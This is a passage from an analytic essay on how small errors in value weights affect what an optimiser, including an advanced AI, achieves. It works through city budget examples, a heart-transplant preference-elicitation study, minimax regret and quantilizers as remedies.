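| All lives are identical, though variety matters | Leaving a value out, or ignoring diminishing returns |
| People misunderstand what wellbeing is | Misjudging what the attribute is |

A discount rate that is only 2 percentage points too high produces enormous errors in the weights, because the error compounds. If the correct rate is zero, discounting at 2 per cent a year gives a year two centuries away less than 2 per cent of its correct weight. Suppose a plan improves 2101 by one unit but makes each of the million years from 2300 half a unit worse. Someone who discounts at 2 per cent counts the later harm as about 0.45 units and accepts the plan, although the true harm is about 500,000 units.

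#### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of the future may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, which would explain how one flaw can do so much damage. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average product is only about 0.03. The product is 0.034 at the 75th percentile and 0.48 at the 99.9th. The toy model treats the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future, and only about 1.5 per cent of futures achieve at least half its value. Their definition of the best feasible future uses the 99.99th percentile instead, where the product is about 0.64, and 0.6 per cent of futures achieve at least half of that.

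These futures are random draws, so the model shows how rare good futures are when nobody aims at them, whereas an AI with nearly correct weights does. Suppose the five factors are amounts of money from a shared budget, with equal true weights, and the AI sets two weights 20 per cent too high and two 20 per cent too low. The product of the factors falls by 7.8 per cent, as much as it would if the budget were cut by 1.6 per cent.

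With many factors, the product can fall by a much larger percentage than the resource-equivalent loss. If there were 34 factors and half the weights were 20 per cent too high and half 20 per cent too low, the product would fall by half. The resource-equivalent loss would be only 2 per cent, because a product of 34 amounts grows with the 34th power of the budget. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider it very implausible that value grows faster than resources, so they would presumably not treat the product as a literal measure of value. But anyone who did could say that small weight errors halve the value.

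#### Fat tails

A second argument is that the very best uses of resources may produce far more value per unit than almost all others. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect this kind of fat-tailed distribution. They give wealth, scientific citations and the intensity of experiences as examples, and suggest that future minds could have experiences far beyond ours. If value is also linear in resources, a mostly great future must devote most of its resources to something very close to the best use.

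An AI with slightly wrong weights can still choose a use nearly as good as the best, even if such uses are rare. Suppose every weight is within 2 per cent of the truth and no score is below zero. The AI's valuation of each possible use is then also within 2 per cent of the truth so, as in the linear city, it can prefer another use to the best one only if the other is truly worth at least 96.1 per cent as much. This holds however fat the tail is and however many uses there are, because nearly all of them are too poor to be mistaken for the best.

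The fat tail is much more dangerous when an AI misjudges an attribute. If the AI's idea of happiness differed slightly from real happiness, the arrangement of matter that best fit its idea might be an ordinary one, with a tiny fraction of the best arrangement's value. Carlsmith imagines camps of hedonists who disagree slightly about what optimal pleasure is, and each camp would consider the others' ideal worlds nearly worthless.

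#### Why diminishing returns may not help

Diminishing returns greatly reduce what the city loses from its mistakes, but Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would do the same for the future, even if there is an upper limit to how much value a universe can contain. The universe may hold vast numbers of other civilisations, in which case anything humanity adds would be a tiny change to the total. A smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny change, so value would be almost linear in what humanity adds.

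The city that already had 950 units in each service was a mild version of this. If the argument is right, an AI with slightly wrong weights could spend everything on the wrong attribute, and its loss would be proportional to the error rather than to the error's square. With every weight off by 2 per cent, the loss could rise from 0.02 per cent to as much as 3.9 per cent, which is nearly two hundred times as large but still far less than most of the value.

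Mistakes about how value grows with resources could lose far more value. Humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value were linear in the number of galaxies and a civilisation behaved as though one were enough, it would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value.

The value of the difference humanity makes might also have a limit low enough to reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural version of this view adds up good and bad things separately and applies a limit to each. They calculate that, on this version, the future would no longer be mostly great if a civilisation spanning the affectable universe devoted even one part in 10²² of its resources to bad things.

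Yet even on this very demanding view, small errors in the weights lose little value. Suppose the good things and the bad things each get a score between 0 and 1, and the AI's weight on the bad score is 0.9 when it should be 1. The bad score can change by at most 1, so by the ceiling on losses the error loses at most 0.1, a tenth of the most the good things could contribute. An AI with the right functional form and nearly the right weight still treats a tiny amount of suffering as ruinous, and will go to great lengths to prevent it.

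A narrow target is not always hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, the next essay in the series, gives the example of aircraft. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but flight is common because engineers aim for it.

### When good and bad nearly cancel

A small percentage error in a weight could be catastrophic when an option contains large amounts of both good and bad. The guarantee of 96.1 per cent fails in that case because it required every score to be zero or more. Suppose an AI can create either 10 units of good and nothing bad, or 1,000 units of good and 985 units of bad. If it weighs good and bad equally, it calculates totals of 10 and 15 and picks the second option. But if bad things should get 2 per cent more weight, that option is worth 1,000 − 1,004.7, or −4.7, which is worse than creating nothing.

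The loss of 14.7 is below the ceiling of 19.7, which is the error of 0.02 times the shift of 985 units. This loss is tiny compared with the amounts of good and bad involved. It is ruinous only when zero is set at the value of a world where nothing exists, which is the zero that matters to someone comparing the future with extinction.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe an outcome with this structure when they discuss views that subtract all the bad from all the good before applying a limit. On such a view, an outcome with a million galaxies of good, a million galaxies of bad and one happy solar system would count as mostly great. If the bad deserved 1 per cent more weight, the same outcome would be worse than extinction by the value of 10,000 good galaxies.

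How often an AI would face such a choice depends on whether it can get the good without the bad. If it can, taking only the good is best under both the correct and the slightly wrong weights. An AI with more options is more likely to find a way to do this. But where the good and the bad are inseparable, as some people think they are in nature or in a free society, it might be unclear even with careful weights whether the whole is worth having.

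### Weights on moral theories

Someone unsure which moral theory is right may also use weights, averaging several theories according to how likely each seems. Moorhouse and MacAskill show that the result depends heavily on how one matches the theories' scales. One method sets extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every theory. Suppose someone using this method divides her confidence equally between three theories, two of which have an upper limit to value. A pleasant civilisation confined to our solar system then scores about 0.53 overall, because it scores 0.8 on each of those two theories and almost 0 on the third, which has no upper limit.

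This method has the same problem as weights that ignore the achievable range. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. The best feasible future according to the unlimited theory became correspondingly better. Because the scale still ran from 0 to 1, the score of every smaller improvement fell to less than a billionth of what it had been, while the weight on the theory stayed the same. Moorhouse and MacAskill call it absurd that this discovery should make the unlimited theory almost irrelevant to decisions about outcomes of a fixed size. Someone who left the weight alone would make the same mistake as the car buyer who kept a weight of 0.7 on price when the prices differed by only $200, but the weight would be wrong by a factor of a billion.

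### The step that fails

If the AI's only error is in its value weights, the argument that human values are fragile fails at the claim that the extreme outcomes are worth little to us. An AI that optimises hard may well go to the opposite extreme on a flat frontier. But if each weight is off by only a small percentage, it does so only when that extreme is nearly as good as the best outcome. The main exception is an outcome in which large amounts of good and bad nearly cancel.

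The same step can still hold if the AI makes a different kind of mistake. An AI that leaves out a value may reduce it to its minimum, which makes the whole outcome worthless if nothing can make up for that value. An AI that treats diminishing returns as constant can do as much damage even if its weights are perfect. An AI that misjudges what an attribute is may fill the world with something that only resembles what we wanted, and this loses more value when the distribution of value is fat-tailed.

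This shifts the dispute to the first step, and to what "slightly" means there. Neth expects proxies to leave things out because many things that matter are hard or impossible to measure, and such an omission can look slight to whoever wrote the objective. Nobody yet knows how often training would produce omissions, spikes or mere misweightings. Cross and colleagues say that calculating the probability of a catastrophe would require a probability distribution over the values an AI might end up with. They suggest starting from machine learning's tendency to favour simple functions, but add that the probability of catastrophe could then be almost anything, depending on the language used to measure simplicity.

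## What can be done when the weights cannot be exactly right?

People who set weights usually know that the numbers may be wrong, and they can plan for it in four ways, each with a drawback. They can use the average of the weights they consider possible, limit the largest loss they could suffer, ask better questions about the weights that matter most, or optimise less hard.

### Use the average weights

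Suppose the linear city thinks there is a 55 per cent chance that clinics deserve a weight of 0.6 and a 45 per cent chance that they deserve 0.4, with parks getting the rest. Dividing the money 55 to 45 might seem prudent. But if the true weights are a with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, an outcome with scores s has an expected value of

p(a·s) + (1 − p)(b·s) = (pa + (1 − p)b)·s.

The bracket on the right contains the mean weights. The same step works for any number of candidates, so the outcome with the highest expected value is always the one that scores highest under the mean weights. Here the mean weight on clinics is 0.51, so the city should give all the money to clinics, just as it would if it were certain that the weight was 0.51. This has an expected value of 51 units, compared with 50.1 for the 55 to 45 split. Uncertainty about the weights is therefore not in itself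 a reason to spread the money.

The result requires the total to be linear in the weights, but not in the spending. With logarithmic value, the city would spend 51 on clinics and 49 on parks, again as if it were certain of 0.51. It would split the money because returns diminish. The expected loss from not knowing the true weights is also much smaller, equivalent to about 2 per cent of the budget. In the linear city it is 9 units out of an attainable 60, or 15 per cent.

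One condition is that the city learns nothing more about the weights before it finishes spending. Suppose it has 100 units this year and another 100 next year, a survey will reveal the true weights in between, and a service that gets no money this year closes for good. Giving parks 1 unit this year lowers this year's expected value by 0.02. It also keeps parks open, so the city can switch to them next year if the survey shows they are the better choice, which raises next year's expected value from 51 to 60. The proof fails here because next year's scores depend on what the weights turn out to be. In this example, uncertainty does justify some hedging, but 1 unit is enough.

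The other condition is that the candidate weights are on comparable scales. Suppose weights of 0.6 on clinics and 0.4 on parks are exactly as likely as the reverse. If both sets sum to 1, the two average weights are equal. But only the ratio between the weights affects what each candidate recommends, so the city could equally well fix the weight on parks at 1. The weight on clinics is then either 1.5 or 0.67, which averages 1.08, and all the money goes to clinics. If the city fixes the weight on clinics at 1 instead, all the money goes to parks. Fixing parks at 1 multiplies the weights in the candidate that favours clinics by 2.5 and those in the other by only 1.67, so the first counts for more in the average. Before averaging, the city has to decide what stays the same across the candidates. If it knows how much good parks do and is unsure only about clinics, fixing parks at 1 is correct.

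Even when both conditions hold, choosing the mean weight does not limit the worst-case loss. If the true weight on clinics is 0.4, the linear city loses 20 units.

### Limit the largest possible loss

A more cautious city could choose the split whose largest possible loss is smallest. Decision theorists call this rule minimax regret, and it needs a range for the weights but no probabilities. Suppose the linear city knows only that the weight on clinics lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If it spends x on clinics, it loses 0.2x when the true weight is 0.4, because all the money should have gone to parks, and 0.2(100 − x) when the true weight is 0.6. The larger of these is its largest possible loss, because Botros and colleagues prove that for a fixed choice the loss is a convex function of the true weights, so its maximum over a range is always at an end.

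The last column of this table uses the probabilities of 45 and 55 per cent from before:

| Spending on clinics | Loss if the weight is 0.4 | Loss if the weight is 0.6 | Largest loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 75 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 9.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 9 |

The mean-weight choice is 100 and the minimax choice is 50. Splitting the money equally halves the city's largest possible loss and reduces the expected value by 1 unit.

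Under the first rule, the mean weight is 0.51 however the city splits the money, so every unit moved to clinics reduces the expected loss by 0.02. The expected loss is therefore lowest when clinics get all the money. The largest loss depends on the worst weight, which is 0.6 while clinics get less than half the money and 0.4 once they get more. Moving money to clinics therefore reduces the largest loss up to the halfway point and increases it afterwards.

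How much to hedge depends on where the range of possible weights lies. If the weight is between 0.45 and 0.65, the minimax split gives clinics 75, and the city loses at most 7.5 units. If the whole range is above 0.5, clinics get everything and the city can't lose anything. With logarithmic value, the minimax split is almost the same as the split based on the middle of the range. For a range from 0.5 to 0.7, the first gives clinics 60.1 and the second gives them 60.

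Minimax regret loses a lot of value when one end of the range is unlikely. If the chance of a weight of 0.6 rose from 55 to 95 per cent, the rule would still split the money equally, with an expected loss of 10 units, compared with 1 unit if everything went to clinics. The minimax choice also depends entirely on the ends of the range, which are often the least certain part of an estimate.

The rule's choice also depends on the units. *On the Variation of Max Regret* (Wilson, 2023) gives the example of a company choosing between two versions of a product. Version A scores 20 for reputation and earns 2 euros per unit sold, while version B scores 44 and earns 1 euro. The company has said only that an extra euro is worth at least 4 points of reputation. If the weights sum to 1 and money is measured in euros, the largest possible loss is 4 for A and 1 for B, so the rule selects B. If money is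 measured in cents, the largest losses are about 19 for A and 100 for B, so the rule selects A.

Neither the products nor the company's preferences have changed. The rule compares losses under different candidate sets of weights, so it needs comparable scales, just as averaging does. Wilson points out that those scales can be set in many reasonable ways, such as giving every attribute the same range or the same standard deviation. Under some of these methods, adding a very poor option to the list can change the scales and therefore the largest losses of the good options.

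### Ask where the answer matters

The city could also try to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. It should give up at most 9 units, its expected loss, to learn the true weights before it spends. Answering some questions would reduce that loss much more than answering others.

If the linear city knows that the weight on clinics is between 0.4 and 0.6, it only needs to find out whether the weight is above 0.5. Knowing this removes the whole loss, even though the weight could still be anywhere in a range of 0.1. If the weight is between 0.7 and 0.9, learning more about it could not change the decision.

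With diminishing returns, every weight matters somewhat. Suppose the city runs clinics, parks and libraries with logarithmic value, true weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and 60 interview questions to divide between them. It estimates each weight separately and then rescales the three to sum to 1. For small independent errors that average zero,

expected loss ≈ ½ × the sum of vᵢ(1/wᵢ − 1),

where vᵢ is the variance of the error in weight i. An error with the same variance costs 13.5 times as much in the libraries' weight as in the clinics' weight, because the factor in brackets is 9 for libraries and 0.67 for clinics.

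If each answer has the same variance v, averaging nᵢ answers reduces the variance to v/nᵢ. One more question about weight i then lowers the loss in proportion to (1/wᵢ − 1)/nᵢ². The city should add each question where this reduction is largest, which makes the reductions about equal for all three weights. The number of questions about each weight is then proportional to the square root of 1/wᵢ − 1, which means 9 questions about clinics, 17 about parks and 34 about libraries. The expected loss is 21 per cent lower than with 20 questions about each.

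The allocation changes if people's answers are equally imprecise in percentage terms. The clinics' weight then has the largest absolute error, and the best division is about 24, 22 and 14. So the city needs to know both how far off each weight is likely to be and how much value an error would lose.

Botros and colleagues use the same principle to decide which robot paths to calculate in advance. Their algorithm uses an upper limit on the loss to look for the weights that the existing paths serve worst, then calculates the next path for those weights.

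#### Weights for heart transplants

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) used careful questioning to seek weights for six objectives of the American system for allocating donor hearts, including years of life gained, survival on the waiting list and access for disadvantaged patients. They asked people to choose between two sets of results for the whole system, because the results are what people ultimately care about, whereas earlier surveys often asked which of two patients should come first. In one sample question, one option had 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list but 95 fewer transplants, among other differences. Participants could also answer that the two were too close to call.

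Each answer rules out the weights that would have implied a different answer. In the first phase, the program finds a central point among the remaining weights and asks the participant to choose between two sets of results that would be equally good under those weights, so either answer rules out a substantial part of the remaining weights. It picks a pair that differs in the direction where the weights are most uncertain. This works well in practice but can stall, so the program switches to a second phase after 30 questions. It lists millions of possible sets of results, asks the participant to rank a small sample through pairwise choices, and discards every set that the ranking shows to be worse than the current best. It repeats this until one set remains, and the proportions of that set give the weights.

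The researchers prove that the final weights are within any chosen distance ε of the true ones, if the participant's values are a weighted sum and every answer is accurate. (They scale the weights so that their squares sum to 1, and measure the straight-line distance between the two sets.) With ε at 0.05, the 26 participants, who came from academic communities, each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of about 40.

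People don't answer perfectly. When participants answered ten further random questions, their learned weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding questions they called too close. Many of the wrong predictions were for near-ties. In simulations with noisy answers, the error in the weights stayed below 0.35 at the highest noise level, compared with a target of 0.05. Asking more questions can't remove a systematic error, such as failing to adjust a weight to the attribute's range.

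Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the participants' weights. The mean-weights result implies that a policy that is best under the average weights also has the highest average value across participants, as long as everyone's weights are on the same scale. Years of life gained had the largest average weight, 0.37, and the distance hearts travel had the smallest, 0.04. Individual weights on waiting-list survival had a standard deviation of 0.20 around a mean of 0.28, so the participants disagreed by far more than the intended measurement error.

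The researchers trained a program to allocate hearts according to these weights and tested it on data from April to December 2019. The program achieved 95 per cent of the value that perfect foresight would have allowed, compared with 66 per cent for the current rules. A simple policy of giving each heart to the patient with the most predicted years to gain achieved 92 per cent, although it ignored the other five objectives. Most of the improvement over the current rules therefore didn't depend on precise weights. The researchers measured value using the learned weights, so these results don't show whether those weights are right.

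#### A small loss does not show that the weights are known

Zilberstein and colleagues decided against stopping a survey as soon as minimax regret was low for the current policies. A small maximum loss on one set of options doesn't imply accurate weights, and they wanted weights that would still be useful when the supply of donors or the available policies changed.

For example, suppose the true weight on clinics is 0.55 and the linear city estimates it at 0.9. The city funds clinics and loses nothing. If clinics then become 1.5 times as expensive, the weight at which clinics and parks tie rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The city still funds clinics when it should fund parks, and it loses 18.5 per cent of the attainable value. From its results at the old prices, the city could infer only that the true weight was above 0.5.

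A low enough loss does guarantee accurate weights when the options form part of a sphere, as in the researchers' own questions, because every set of weights then has a different best outcome. The largest loss on such a set is exactly half the square of the largest possible weight error, or 0.125 per cent for an error of 0.05. Whether that accuracy is worth pursuing depends on whether anyone will use the weights again. For a single decision, the questions can stop when no remaining answer could make much difference.

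### Optimise less hard

The last response leaves the weights alone and changes how the optimiser chooses. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI presented in *New paper* (2015), picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best. It starts with a base distribution, such as how likely a person is to take each possible action. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks these actions by its own objective and draws one from the top 10 per cent. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formally defines the cutoff as the lowest score that a draw from the base distribution exceeds with probability at most q, where q is 0.1 in this example.

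Because the quantilizer spreads all its probability over a tenth of the base distribution, it can't make any action more than ten times as likely as before. The expected amount of any harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution, even if nobody has thought of that harm. If people acting normally would cause a disaster once in a million times, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. A maximiser has no such limit, since it may choose the action that causes the disaster every time.

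Quantilizing does very little about weight errors. In the city with logarithmic value, the true weights are 0.6 and 0.4, but the optimiser uses 0.5 and 0.5. If every split is equally likely in the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer spends between 45 and 55 per cent of the budget on clinics. Its expected loss is equivalent to 2.2 per cent of the budget, slightly more than the maximiser's 2.0 per cent, because its random choice is still centred on the wrong split and the spread around that split adds further loss. With perfect weights, the quantilizer would lose about 0.2 per cent and the maximiser nothing.

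Quantilizing loses more value when returns are constant. The national agency that set its clinics weight 0.02 too low lost an average of 0.08 units per town, or 0.13 per cent of the attainable value. With a 0.1-quantilizer, it would send an average of 95 units to the service it favoured and 5 to the other. This would slightly reduce the loss in the 40 towns where it favoured the wrong service but waste money in the other 960. The average loss would rise to 1.32 units, or 2.1 per cent. A 0.01-quantilizer would lose only 0.20 units, but its limit on hidden costs is weaker, at a factor of 100.

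The essay *when to use quantilization* argues that quantilizing gives the best guarantee when an action may be far worse than the stated objective implies, but not better, and when the actions in the base distribution do little hidden harm on average. If the hidden harm of every action is capped, the best guarantee comes from either maximising or imitating the base distribution, depending on the size of the cap. When the scores have a limited range, small weight errors usually imply a low cap, which favours maximising. The essay considers such a cap unrealistic for AI systems in general, because their actions could do astronomical harm, but that harm would have to come from something other than a small error in the weights.

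Quantilizing can help a great deal with those other mistakes. For example, the linear optimiser with the right weights of 0.6 and 0.4 lost everything when value was logarithmic. A 0.1-quantilizer with the same objective, and a base distribution covering all possible splits, gives parks between 0 and 10, and its expected loss is equivalent to 49 per cent of the budget. If the base distribution contains only realistic budgets, with 50 to 70 for clinics, the loss falls to 1.8 per cent. But a maximiser confined to the same budgets would give clinics 70 and lose only 2.2 per cent, so most of the protection comes from excluding the extreme splits.

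MIRI warns that the results depend strongly on the base distribution and that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One difficulty is that the limit on risk weakens with each choice. If a harm depends on a sequence of choices, a 0.1-quantilizer can multiply the probability of that sequence by ten at each step. After six steps, the sequence can be a million times as likely, so the guarantee no longer limits the risk of a disaster that had a one-in-a-million chance under the base distribution.
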